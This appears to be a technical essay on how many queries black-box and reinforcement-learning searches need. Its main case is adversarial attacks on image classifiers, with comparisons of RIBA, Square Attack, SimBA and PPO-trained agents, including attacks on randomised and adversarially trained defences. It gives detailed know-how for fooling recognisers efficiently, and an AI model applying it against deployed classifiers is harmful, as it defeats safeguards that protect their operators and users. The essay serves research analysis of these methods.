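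Less extreme recognisers can cause the same trouble if all the sampled inputs earn nearly the same reward. For a bell-curve policy with standard deviation σ, the gradient with respect to its centre is at most the standard deviation of the rewards divided by σ. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a similar bound for language models, which holds however far the average reward is from its best value. In three of the seven datasets they examined, many inputs had low rewards that hardly varied. Raising the learning rate or making the sampling more random did not solve the problem, but first training the model on examples of good answers helped. For some datasets, 1% of the inputs was enough for this training.

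Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran into a related problem they call a vicious circle. If the agent's actions are too similar, the critic predicts nearly the same reward for all of them. Its slopes then give the policy little guidance, so the policy keeps producing similar actions. Their agent made a digit classifier output a chosen wrong label in only 6% of attempts when each pixel could change by up to 30% of its range. They list 100% for a genetic algorithm under the same limit, although it used 996 queries on average and their agent stopped after 100 steps. They describe the results as preliminary, but an agent that assumes nothing about its target is not guaranteed to succeed.

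The choice of search method can also matter against the same recogniser. Doerr discusses "jump" functions, which return the number of correct bits except near the target. Suppose a recogniser of 20-bit strings returns 0 when 17, 18 or 19 bits are correct, and also when three or fewer are. A searcher that accepts only improvements reaches 16 correct bits and then has to flip the four wrong bits at once, which is one of 4,845 possible sets of four. Another searcher could start from a string with about ten correct bits and flip each bit in turn, flipping it back before trying the next. The counts would show which bits were wrong, so it could work out the target and submit it within 22 queries.

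### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search method is best for all problems. They consider a finite set of inputs X and a finite set of values Y. A function f gives each input one value, so there are |Y|^|X| possible functions. An algorithm chooses each new input on the basis of the inputs and values it has already seen, and never queries the same input twice. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of queries m and any sequence d of m values, the theorem is:

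Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), where both sums run over all functions f

Here P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a obtains the sequence d in its first m queries to f. Any measure of performance that depends only on d therefore has the same average over all functions for both algorithms. For example, an algorithm that looks for high values by moving uphill does no better on average than one that moves downhill. The theorem also applies to algorithms that make random choices, but it does not account for computing time.

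This is because, if all functions are equally likely, the value at a new input is independent of every value seen so far. Each sequence of m values then has probability 1/|Y|^m, whatever the algorithm does.

Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* discusses a sharper version of the no-free-lunch theorem for smaller sets of equally likely functions. All algorithms have the same average performance on such a set if and only if it is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's values among the inputs always produces another function in the set.

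The functions that accept exactly one string form a closed set, because a shuffle only changes which string each function accepts. The functions that count correct bits do not form a closed set, because flipping one bit always changes the count by exactly one, and most shuffles destroy this pattern. The theorem therefore applies to the yes-or-no recogniser but not to the counting one. Closed sets are also rare. Of the 65,535 non-empty sets of yes-or-no functions on two-bit strings, only 31 are closed.

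The usual reply to the theorem is that real recognisers also have structure. A classifier's score for "cat" normally changes little when one pixel value moves by one step. Igel and Toussaint show that a set of functions is not closed under permutation if no function in the set can jump across the full range of values between neighbouring inputs. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) identifies a condition under which searching near good inputs beats blind search.

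But knowing that an objective has structure is not enough to choose an algorithm. Wolpert and Macready stress that someone has to know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, repeats the point and explains that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is applied to. A claim that reinforcement learning suits recognisers in general therefore needs evidence about recognisers, because the generality of the method is not enough to support it.

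Attacks on image classifiers use such knowledge. Krone and colleagues describe an earlier attack that assumes nearby pixels have similar slopes and that slopes change little from one step to the next. Their own method designs a perturbation on a 32 by 32 pixel grid and enlarges it to fit the photograph. For a 299 by 299 pixel photograph, this reduces the search from 268,203 numbers to 3,072.

Another method, Square Attack, adds random squares to the picture because convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, are especially vulnerable to them, according to *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025). When Krone and colleagues tested it on a convolutional network, it fooled the network on 99.6% of photographs and needed an average of 221 queries when it succeeded. SimBA, which tries random directions from a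 fixed set, fooled it on 84.8%, with an average of 1,567 queries. This large gap fits the view that knowledge of the target's structure matters a great deal, though the two attacks differ in other ways too.

Many inputs also tend to fool a real recogniser, which makes even blind search faster. According to Igel and Toussaint, if n inputs succeed and their positions follow no pattern, any search that never repeats a query needs an average of (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) queries to find one. If the yes-or-no recogniser accepted 1,000 strings instead of one, the average would fall from about 524,000 queries to about 1,048.

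### Recognisers that answer randomly or change during the search

A main assumption of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues is that the classifier does not retrain, adapt or take countermeasures between queries. A recogniser can meet this condition even if its answers are random. For example, one defence they mention keeps several different models and picks one at random for each query. Each input then has a fixed average reward, and the score-function estimator is still unbiased if the agent aims to maximise that average.

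Randomness increases the number of queries the search needs. Suppose a picture's score varies between queries with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the average scores of two pictures differ by 0.01. The searcher has to submit each picture about 200 times before the expected difference is twice its standard error. A single success is also weaker evidence than it would be against one fixed model. If the system picks one of three models at random for each query, a picture that fools only one of them will fail on two submissions out of three on average.

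Updates during the search are harder to deal with, because the earlier answers came from an older version of the recogniser. Suppose the recogniser that counts correct bits switches to a new random target after every query. Earlier counts then give no information about the current target, so the search takes 1,048,576 queries on average instead of at most 21. If the target changes only once every 1,000 queries, the 21-query search will usually finish before the next change. How long a recogniser has to stay the same therefore depends on how quickly the agent can learn.

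Wolpert and Macready also proved a version of their theorem for functions that change between queries. Any two algorithms perform equally well after the first query, on average over all the ways the function could change. An agent can do better only if its designer knows something about the changes, for example that updates to the recognition system are small or infrequent. After a small update, an agent can reasonably continue from its current policy if it discards its stored rewards.

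## How many queries learning from outcomes takes

The more values an agent can change, the more queries it needs to tell a useful change from a useless one. The cat photograph has 3,072 values, so the agent needs many queries even with the simplest possible reward.

### The cost of dimension

Suppose the reward is linear, so its gradient g is the same everywhere, and let d be the number of values. The zeroth-order formula estimates the gradient by multiplying a random direction w by the change in reward per unit step along w. For a linear reward, that change is exactly g·w, the sum of the products of matching entries in g and w, so the estimate is (g·w)w.

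On average this estimate equals g, but a single one is far too long. Its expected squared length is:

E[(g·w)² |w|²] = (d + 2) |g|²

We can check this by rotating the axes so that g points along the first one. Then g·w is |g|w₁, and the expression becomes |g|² times the average of w₁²(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²). For a standard bell curve, w₁⁴ averages 3 and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1, so the total is d + 2.

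One of those d + 2 parts is signal, and the other d + 1 are noise. Averaging over N directions divides the noise by N, so the cat photograph needs 3,073 directions to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Even then, the estimate typically points about 45 degrees away from the true gradient. The angle is about 80 degrees after 100 directions and about 89 after one.

Nudging each of the 3,072 numbers in turn also takes 3,073 queries, and for a linear reward it gives the gradient exactly. Random directions therefore don't give an accurate gradient in fewer queries, but they let the agent start moving earlier. A step at 80 degrees to the gradient gains about 18% as much as a step of the same length along it. Thirty such steps take about as many queries as finding the exact gradient once, and together they gain about five times as much as one step along the exact gradient.

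The factor of d also appears in the general theory. Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015) proved in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* that methods using Gaussian random directions usually need at most d times as many iterations as ordinary gradient methods. They assume the function being minimised is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false minima. For smooth functions, they also give an accelerated version whose error shrinks in proportion to d²/k², where k is the number of iterations.

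*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) proved that no method can avoid the factor of d in the worst case. The proof covers convex functions with slopes of limited size, searched within a ball. Each function is an average over random data, and each round uses a fresh random draw. Coming within ε of the best value takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds if the algorithm receives full gradients, d/ε² if it receives the function's value at two points for the same draw, and at least d²/ε² if it receives only one value. With d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, that makes 100 rounds, about 307,000 rounds and at least about 944 million rounds.

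Two values help so much because they share the same randomness, which cancels when the algorithm subtracts one from the other. A recogniser that always returns the same scores for the same input allows this comparison, but one that picks one of several models at random for each query does not, since the two queries may reach different models. Random selection therefore adds more queries than one might expect, although the increase from d to d² is not inevitable. Duchi and colleagues note that for linear functions, one value per round does about as well as two.

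Kinks, where a slope changes abruptly, can also increase the number of queries needed. If the function is the distance from a point and the search starts at that point, the squared length of the gradient estimate grows with d² instead of d. Duchi and colleagues avoid this by first shifting the starting point slightly at random, which makes the comparison unlikely to straddle a kink. With this shift, kinks increase the number of queries by at most a factor of log d.

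These bounds don't predict how many queries a particular attack will need. The lower bounds mean that every method is this slow on some function in the class, but a recogniser whose structure the designer understands may be much easier to attack. The upper bounds don't apply directly either, because a neural network's score is not a convex function of the picture.

### What a baseline is worth

A baseline makes a much bigger difference in 3,072 dimensions than in the one-dimensional threshold example. Recht's *The Policy of Truth* shows why with an example in which the reward is minus the squared distance to a target. For a bell-curve policy with a fixed standard deviation σ in d dimensions, the length of the plain REINFORCE estimate grows with d to the power 1.5, which Recht calls "rather troubling".

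The table assumes that the target is at distance 1 from the policy's centre and that d = 3,072. It gives the number of queries needed to reduce the noise to the size of the signal, excluding any used for the baseline.

| Baseline | σ = 0.018 | σ = 0.00018 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 million | 24 billion |
| Reward at the current point | 2.4 million | 3,300 |
| Average reward | 4,600 | 3,100 |

An agent with no baseline does best with the larger σ, but it still needs about d² queries. It multiplies each random direction by the whole reward, although only the differences between rewards hold information. Shrinking σ reduces those differences but not the reward itself, so the noise gets worse.

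The reward at the current point is −1, but at σ = 0.018 the average reward across random draws is −2, because in so many dimensions nearly every random step leads away from the target. Subtracting the current point's reward therefore leaves all the rewards with a shared offset of about −1, which subtracting the average would remove. With tiny steps the two baselines are nearly equal, but such steps may not work if the recogniser rounds pixel values. A standard deviation of 0.00018 is about a twentieth of one colour step in an image file, so rounding would erase almost every change.

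Recht also warns that adding a constant to every reward can slow learning, and expects that subtracting a million from rewards between 0 and 1 would make it take a million times as long. If anything, this is an underestimate, because the noise grows roughly a millionfold and averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of queries. The agent would need around a trillion times as many queries for the same accuracy. But a baseline removes the offset completely, so the objection applies only to REINFORCE without one.

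Qiu and colleagues measured how much a better baseline helps in an attack on a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. Their algorithm computes both its averaged baseline and its gradient estimate from a buffer of recent queries. If the agent makes only K new queries per step but keeps those from the last N steps, it averages over N × K queries.

With ZO-AdaMM, one of two rules tested for turning gradient estimates into steps, the standard method needed about 6,530 iterations for the attack to succeed. The averaged baseline cut this to 3,260, and reusing queries cut it further to 1,100, a reported 5.92-fold reduction from the standard method. With R-AdaZO, the other rule, which already damps noise, the numbers were 2,330, 1,240 and 856, a 2.72-fold reduction overall.

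These are averages over five runs against one small network, so the exact factors may not hold elsewhere. But both changes helped under both rules, and neither requires any knowledge of the recogniser. The amount of useful reuse is limited because reuse biases the estimate. In Qiu and colleagues' bound, the variance falls in proportion to 1/N, while the squared bias rises with N and with the square of the step size. A longer buffer therefore needs smaller steps.

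### Bits per query

Better averaging cannot get more out of an answer than the answer contains. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both outcomes are equally likely, and no yes-or-no answer carries more than that. If the chance of success is p, the average information per answer is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A success-or-failure outcome carries an average of 1 bit of information when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.01 at 0.1%. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, uses this calculation to argue that reinforcement learning learns least per attempt when the agent is still bad at its task. Gradient estimates are also noisiest then. At a success rate of 0.1%, a batch of 100 queries contains no success about 90% of the time, and in most of the other batches a single lucky success determines how the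 policy changes.

A confidence score gives more information than a label, but a score rounded to two decimals has only 101 possible values and so carries at most 6.7 bits. With white-box access, a single backward pass through the network gives the signs of all 3,072 slopes, which is up to 3,072 bits.

However, an attack can use any perturbation that fools the recogniser. If 1% of the policy's proposals do, finding one takes about 6.6 bits of information. At 0.08 bits per answer, that would be about 80 queries, close to the average of 100 that repeated sampling needs.

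How much such counting explains is in dispute, mostly for language models. Developers train these models to solve problems by having them write long answers, which a program marks right or wrong, so the program is in effect a label-only recogniser. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that each answer gives the training process only about one bit of information, however long the answer is. Ordinary training on text gives some information with every token (a word or part of a word). One of the paper's runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which would provide at most about 320,000 bits.

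In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compares how much information a model can get per token from predicting text and from learning by outcomes. Predicting the next token provides about 3 bits per token for most of training, and never more than 16. An answer of 10,000 tokens that earns a single right-or-wrong mark provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, and a task that takes a million tokens provides less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that marks for partial success could raise the limits for RL. He also notes that some information is more valuable than other information, and that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little.

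Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, took up that last point in a July 2026 essay. Reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand steps, though it should be hopelessly slow if only the number of bits mattered. Millidge argues that it works because the few bits are all about the task. Most of what a model learns from predicting text has no bearing on whether its answers are right, and acts as noise for that purpose. Training a model to imitate its own successful answers supplies far more bits per answer, but Millidge says it works less well.

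The explanation applies only if the starting model is already good enough to need just a small correction. Reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from nothing, and the older game-playing agents that did start from nothing needed enormous amounts of play. Millidge calls the argument speculative and offers no new measurements. The argument does fit Razin and colleagues' finding that a little training on good answers can rescue a policy whose rewards hardly vary.

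Millidge accepts Ord and Schulman's arithmetic but disagrees with them about what it predicts. A count of bits measures how much an agent could learn from the answers to its queries, but gives little indication of how much it needs to learn. Ord's most extreme ratios don't apply to an agent that alters photographs if it gets an answer after every action. An agent that makes 20 edits before its first query is closer to a language model, which takes many actions before it gets an answer.

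### Does simple random search do as well?

In the 2018 post, Recht also claims that wherever policy gradients succeed, a dramatically simpler and more robust algorithm will match or beat them. When a paper reports that genetic algorithms compete with its method, he takes this as a sign that the method is a poor version of random search.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, tested this on six standard tasks in which a simulated body must swim, run or walk. Their policy is just a table of weights that turns sensor readings into joint movements. The algorithm runs one episode with all the weights shifted in a random direction and another with them shifted the opposite way. It then moves the weights towards whichever did better, by an amount proportional to the difference in reward. Three refinements scale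 the steps by the spread of recent rewards, put the sensor readings on a common scale, and drop the least successful directions.

The table shows the average number of episodes each method needed to reach a set reward. Natural gradients and TRPO are both policy gradient methods. For natural gradients, the table gives results for the better of two kinds of policy. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy, which here is a neural network.

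| Task | Random search | Natural gradient | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 427 | 1,450 | not reached |
| Hopper | 1,973 | 8,640 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,707 | 6,000 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 24,000 | 25,680 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 20,800 | 30,000 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

Random search was fastest on four of the six tasks, but the comparison is loose. Mania and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers, and picked the best settings for their own from a grid, using three random seeds. When they repeated the training with 100 seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on five tasks but only 20% on Walker2d. Random search also relied on its other refinements for some tasks. With only step scaling, it needed 392,000 episodes on Walker2d and never reached the target on Humanoid.

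Mania and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses, and much of their criticism is about how the whole field measures efficiency. Published counts leave out the episodes researchers use to find good settings. Someone attacking a recogniser would have to make those queries too.

*Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) explains when each approach should do better. Random search of this kind explores in parameter space by changing the policy's weights and observing the result. A policy gradient method explores in action space. It tries a different action and, if the result is better, works out which weights to change using the policy's own derivatives, which can be computed without queries.

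In the simplest example, an agent predicts one number from b features and is told only its squared error. If it explores by varying its parameters, it needs on the order of b²/ε⁴ rounds to come within ε of the best average error. Varying its actions, which here are the predictions, reduces this to the order of 1/ε⁴, because the agent only has to find out whether the prediction should go up or down.

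Longer episodes change the picture. Let d now be the number of weights in the policy, p the number of values in each action and H the number of steps in an episode. Vemula and colleagues prove that exploring in parameters needs at most on the order of d²/ε³ episodes to reach a point where the squared slope is below ε. Exploring in actions needs at most p²H⁴/ε⁴, because the agent has to work out which of the H actions made the difference. Leaving out constants, the bound for actions is the lower one when:

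pH² < d√ε

The simulated-body tasks are far from meeting this condition. A linear policy for HalfCheetah maps 17 sensor readings to 6 joint values, so it has 102 weights, while an episode can last 1,000 steps, which makes pH² 6 million. In Vemula and colleagues' experiments on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, exploring in actions worked better for short episodes, but exploring in parameters overtook it as episodes grew longer. They also trained a network with 21,840 weights to name handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each episode in that task is a single action, and REINFORCE learned faster than the random search of Mania and colleagues.

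Both bounds are upper limits, so comparing them does not prove which method is faster. The experimental results are still consistent with the condition. Recht's claim is well supported for small policies and long episodes, but poorly supported for large policies and short episodes.

When an agent attacks a single photograph with a Gaussian policy of fixed width, exploring in parameters is the same as exploring in actions, because the parameters are the centre of the perturbation. The equivalence with zeroth-order optimisation implies this. The two differ when a network proposes perturbations for many photographs. With a million weights, 3,072 output values, one-step episodes and ε = 0.01, the left side of the condition is 3,072 and the right side is 100,000, which favours exploring in actions.

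The bound for actions is probably too pessimistic for agents that make several edits. Vemula and colleagues assume that the agent cannot return to the same state to compare two actions, because its surroundings change at random. But an agent that edits a file or a network packet can usually restore a saved copy and try a different edit.

### Smaller searches and better starts

If the number of queries grows with the number of values, searching over fewer values reduces it. Krone and colleagues enlarge a 32 by 32 perturbation to fit a 299 by 299 photograph, which cuts the number of values by a factor of 87. Under the bounds of Duchi and colleagues, the worst-case number of queries then falls by the same factor when the agent can make clean comparisons, and by a factor of about 7,600 when it cannot.

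A smaller space helps only if it contains much of the gradient. Suppose an agent restricts itself to 300 directions chosen at random from the 3,072. It can measure the slope along each with 301 queries, but together they contain only about 10% of the gradient's squared length on average, so the resulting step is hardly better than one based on 300 random directions in the full space. If the 300 directions are instead patterns to which the recogniser is unusually sensitive, and contain half the squared length, 301 queries give the agent a direction within 45 degrees of the true gradient. In the full space that would take ten times as many queries.

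Reducing the number of weights in the policy is of limited use for saving queries. Thinking Machines compared ordinary training, which adjusts all of a language model's weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes them and trains a much smaller added set. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as ordinary training even at its smallest setting, which added about 3 million weights to a model with 8 billion. In a larger test with another model, training progressed almost identically at every size of the added set.

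Schulman and colleagues had expected this, since even 3 million weights can easily hold 320,000 bits. The result also fits Vemula and colleagues' bound for exploring in actions, which does not depend on the number of weights. Using the smaller set of weights saved memory but did not let the model learn from fewer answers. But in random search over parameters, removing any weight should reduce the number of queries needed.

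The placement of LoRA's added weights mattered more than their number. LoRA did worse when confined to the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, than when applied to the layers that process each token separately. In a test on ordinary text training, this held even when both versions had about 250 million weights.

A better starting policy also reduces the number of queries needed, by making successes more common. Raising the initial success rate from 0.1% to 10% cuts the average number of queries needed for a first success from 1,000 to 10, and each yes-or-no answer then provides about 40 times as much information. An attacker might get such a policy from perturbations that fooled a substitute model. Once the substitute exists, finding these perturbations takes no queries to the real target.

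The designer can also follow Patel's recommendation to give the agent harder tasks as it improves, so that it neither fails nor succeeds nearly every time. An attack on an image classifier, for example, could start with a large perturbation budget and shrink it as more attempts succeed. The early successes would exceed the final budget, so they would count only as training.

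## One search per input, or one agent trained on many

An attacker can train a reinforcement learning agent from scratch on each picture, discarding what it learned once it finds an adversarial example, or train one agent on thousands of pictures and apply its policy to new ones. Starting from scratch needs no queries in advance, but the agent has to rediscover the recogniser's weaknesses every time. A trained policy makes better first guesses, but the queries used in training must be subtracted from any it saves later.

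Researchers disagree about which approach uses queries better. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argued in 2019 for carrying knowledge over from one picture to the next, and complained that gradient-estimating attacks "squander what they learn". Krone and colleagues instead train a new agent for every picture. They point out that black-box attacks usually aim to alter each picture independently with as few queries as possible, and that a separate training phase departs from this goal.

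### An agent trained for a single picture

Krone and colleagues based their attack, RIBA, on a simplified version of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as the movements of a robot's joints. The state is the photograph, the action is a perturbation, and the reward is based on the logarithms of the scores.

The policy in soft actor-critic is normally a neural network that takes the state as input, but RIBA's policy takes no input and has only the adjustable centres and widths of its bell curves. The critic is a network with one hidden layer of six units and about 18,400 weights, and its only input is the perturbation.

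The search starts with five random perturbations, at one query each. After that, every round follows the same steps:

1. The agent draws a perturbation from its bell curves and submits the altered photograph.
2. If the recogniser returns a wrong label, the search ends.
3. Otherwise, the agent stores the perturbation together with its reward.
4. It updates the critic 40 times, using batches of stored results.
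5. It updates the policy 120 times by following the critic's slope.

The updates need no queries, so the agent can make 160 of them for each answer it receives. The number of updates matters only a little. With 20 policy updates per query instead of 120, the average attack took 120 queries instead of 107.

The policy's objective also includes a bonus for randomness, which stops the bell curves from narrowing too early. The algorithm adjusts this bonus to keep the policy near a target level of randomness. By convention, the target is minus the number of values in an action, here −3,072. If all the curves had the same width, this target would give each a standard deviation of about 0.09, before the formula squeezes the perturbation into the budget. Krone and colleagues set the target to −3 instead, which would give about 0.24. This wider search cut the average number of queries from 306 to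 107.

The logarithm in the reward had a larger effect. When Krone and colleagues left it out, the average number of queries rose from 107 to 579, and the success rate fell from 100% to 99%. Suppose a perturbation raises the score for "dog" from 0.0001 to 0.001 and lowers the score for "cat" from 0.9999 to 0.999. The difference between the scores changes by only 0.0018, but the difference between their logarithms changes by 2.3. Without the logarithm, a critic would have to detect tiny differences in reward early in the search, when most perturbations barely affect the scores.

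Krone and colleagues ran these tests on 200 photographs with three repetitions, so small differences such as 107 against 110 queries mean little. The two large effects are far bigger than such noise, and they suggest that the method's efficiency depends heavily on choosing the reward and the amount of exploration carefully.

### A problem with only one state

Krone and colleagues describe their attack as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem. Such a process specifies the states, the actions, the reward for each action, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. In RIBA, every action leads back to the same photograph with probability 1.

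A decision process with a single state is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler picks one of a row of machines, sees what it pays and picks again, and no choice affects what the machines will pay later. In RIBA, each possible perturbation corresponds to a machine, and the choices form a continuous range.

The textbook gambler also wants to win as much as possible along the way, whereas RIBA's rewards before the first success matter only as guidance, so its task is closer still to plain optimisation. Krone and colleagues' simplifications to soft actor-critic support this reading. They removed the state from the policy and the critic, and they removed the machinery for predicting rewards from later steps because there are no later steps. They kept the stored results, the critic and the randomness bonus, all of which could be used without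 states by an optimiser that fits a model to its past results.

RIBA therefore solves a bandit problem, although it uses tools from reinforcement learning. This does not make it a worse attack, because with a single photograph and a fixed recogniser there is nothing to plan for. Treating the problem as a longer sequence would make it harder to tell which action had helped.

Having one state also lets the agent submit several perturbations at once, because no perturbation changes the state for the others. The average attack took 107 queries when they were submitted singly, 24 batches of eight, or 13 batches of 64. Batching therefore saves time but raises the total number of queries, to as many as 192 with batches of eight and 832 with batches of 64. Krone and colleagues call the ability to batch queries unique to RIBA, but this is an overstatement, since a zeroth-order method that averages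 over several random directions can also submit those together.

### RIBA against random search

The main alternative in these comparisons is the random search that *Square Attack* (2019) introduced. It starts by covering the picture with coloured stripes. It then repeatedly recolours a square at a random position, keeping each change only if it makes the recogniser more likely to err. The search involves no training and carries nothing over from one picture to the next.

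Krone and colleagues compared the two attacks on three image classifiers. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16 work on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Inception-v3 is also a convolutional network, while ViT-B/16 is a transformer, a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The budget under the maximum norm was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet.

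| Recogniser | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| ResNet-18 | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3 | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Inception-v3 | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16 | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16 | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

RIBA needed 27% fewer queries on average than Square Attack on CIFAR-10. But Krone and colleagues chose nearly all of RIBA's settings on that same classifier and data, while they ran Square Attack with the settings its inventors suggest. The table excludes the queries spent tuning RIBA. On ImageNet, where they reused the CIFAR-10 settings with one adjustment for Inception's image size, Square Attack needed fewer queries on average in both comparisons.

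On transformers, RIBA's median query count was 23% lower than Square Attack's, but its average was 52% higher, so it was faster on a typical photograph and much slower on some others. Krone and colleagues attribute RIBA's lower median to Square Attack's stripes, which its inventors designed for convolutional networks before transformers became common in vision. That explanation fits the Inception results, where half of Square Attack's successes took 31 queries or fewer.

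Krone and colleagues also report that on the most difficult 5% of photographs for Inception, RIBA needed 2,069 queries on average and Square Attack needed 2,779. They conclude that RIBA is superior on difficult pictures. If that 5% was each attack's own hardest cases, the other 95% took about 143 queries on average with RIBA and 86 with Square Attack.

However, the averages leave out failures. RIBA failed on eight of the 1,000 Inception photographs and Square Attack on four, and each failure used all 10,000 queries. RIBA's four extra failures therefore used 40,000 queries, slightly more than the roughly 35,500 it saved on the hardest successes. With so few failures, the difference between eight and four could easily be chance, but the evidence that RIBA does better on hard pictures is still weak.

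RIBA's last test was against a classifier hardened by adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. RIBA fooled it on 18 of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. Projected gradient descent, a strong white-box attack that takes many small gradient steps, also reached 18%, and the single-step fast gradient sign method reached 13%.

Matching a white-box attack without gradients is a good result, though with a sample of 100, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 27%. The attack also needed many queries. The 18 successes took 1,117 queries on average, but the 82 failures took 820,000 in total, so RIBA used about 46,700 queries for each adversarial example. Krone and colleagues did not run Square Attack on this classifier, so the test does not show which black-box method works better against a hardened target.

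### A policy trained on many pictures

In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on thousands of pictures and then froze it. The state contains the current picture, its correct label and the recogniser's scores. In each action, the agent chooses a few of the picture's 3,072 numbers and changes each by a small amount. The next state contains the altered picture and its new scores. An episode ends when the recogniser makes a mistake or the agent reaches a step limit, and the next episode starts with another picture.

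Domico and colleagues tested two agents, each rewarded for the fall in the correct label's lead, which is its score minus the highest score among the other labels. The fixed-budget agent must keep the total change to the input within a Euclidean distance of 0.5. The penalty agent has no hard limit, but any increase in the total change is subtracted from its reward.

This problem is sequential, unlike RIBA's, because the best edit can depend on earlier edits. But the agent has much less reason to plan ahead, since the environment keeps an edit only if it brings an immediate improvement and otherwise restores the previous picture. The agent therefore cannot accept a temporary setback for a larger gain later. With only one step per picture, the policy would solve a contextual bandit problem, in which the agent sees some information before each choice but its choices have no lasting effect.

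The policy is a neural network that takes the picture as input, so its weights can store patterns that hold across pictures. Domico and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The recogniser was a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They trained the agent on 5,000 test pictures and held back another 5,000.

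In the first version of the work, from March 2025, an action changed three numbers by at most 0.01 each. If every action changed three new numbers by the full 0.01, it would take 833 actions to use up the budget of 0.5. This helps explain why attacks took hundreds of queries.

The table compares policies before and after 5,000 training episodes. The last row comes from a separate test on pictures the agent had not trained on.

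| Policy | Fixed-budget agent: success | Fixed-budget agent: median queries | Penalty agent: success | Penalty agent: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.1% | 1,001 | 60.7% | 961 |
| Trained, training pictures | 75.0% | 554 | 86.6% | 608 |
| Trained, new pictures | 75% | 515 | 85% | 647 |

The untrained policy chooses its edits at random, yet it fooled the classifier on about 60% of pictures because the environment discards every edit that doesn't help. The result is a working random search. Training raised the success rate by 16 percentage points for the fixed-budget agent and 26 for the penalty agent, and cut the median number of queries by 45% and 37% respectively. Most of the trained agents' successes would still have happened with random search alone.

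The learned policies also worked on new pictures. In the same separate test, the fixed-budget agent needed 549 queries on training pictures and 515 on new ones, and the penalty agent needed 594 and 647. The differences in success, queries and distortion between training and new pictures were not statistically significant. This does not prove that performance was equal, but any loss appears to be small. The new pictures came from the same collection and the agents attacked the same recogniser, so the result does not show that a policy would work on other kinds of pictures or against another recogniser.

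### The comparison with Square Attack

Domico and colleagues also compared their agents with Square Attack as training went on. The figures below are averages over the two agents and, for Square Attack, over two Euclidean budgets.

| Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 69.1% | 784 | 0.425 |
| Agents, first 100 episodes | 65.6% | 1,279 | 0.361 |
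| Agents, last 100 episodes | 82.2% | 831 | 0.411 |

By the end of training, the agents succeeded 13 percentage points more often than Square Attack and made slightly smaller changes, but their median query count was 47 higher. On these figures, an attacker who only wanted to save queries on successful attacks would never make up for the queries used in training.

A revised version, published in the Findings of the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, reports a stronger main result, a success rate 17 percentage points higher than Square Attack's with 31% fewer queries. It adds tests on two more recognisers (another convolutional network and a transformer) and lets each action change five numbers by up to 0.05.

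The agent behind this headline result changed the pictures more than Square Attack did, with an average distortion of 0.42 compared with 0.30. Larger changes make any attack easier, and in Domico and colleagues' tests the success rate rose with the distortion limit. The comparison therefore mixes the benefits of training and a looser limit.

In the same case at equal distortion, the agent's success rate is 60% and Square Attack's is 48%. The agent averages 255 queries and Square Attack averages 273, a saving of about 7%. The agent's 12-point advantage in success rate is still considerable, but most of the saving in queries disappears.

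These success rates are not comparable with RIBA's, because RIBA's budget of 8/255 under the maximum norm allows a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 picture, several times the distortion of Domico and colleagues' agents. RIBA's success on every picture reflects this more generous limit, and the two methods have not been compared under equal conditions.

### When training pays for itself

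The comparison at equal distortion does not count the queries used to train the agent. If training takes T queries and the policy saves s queries on each success, the savings equal the training queries after T/s successes.

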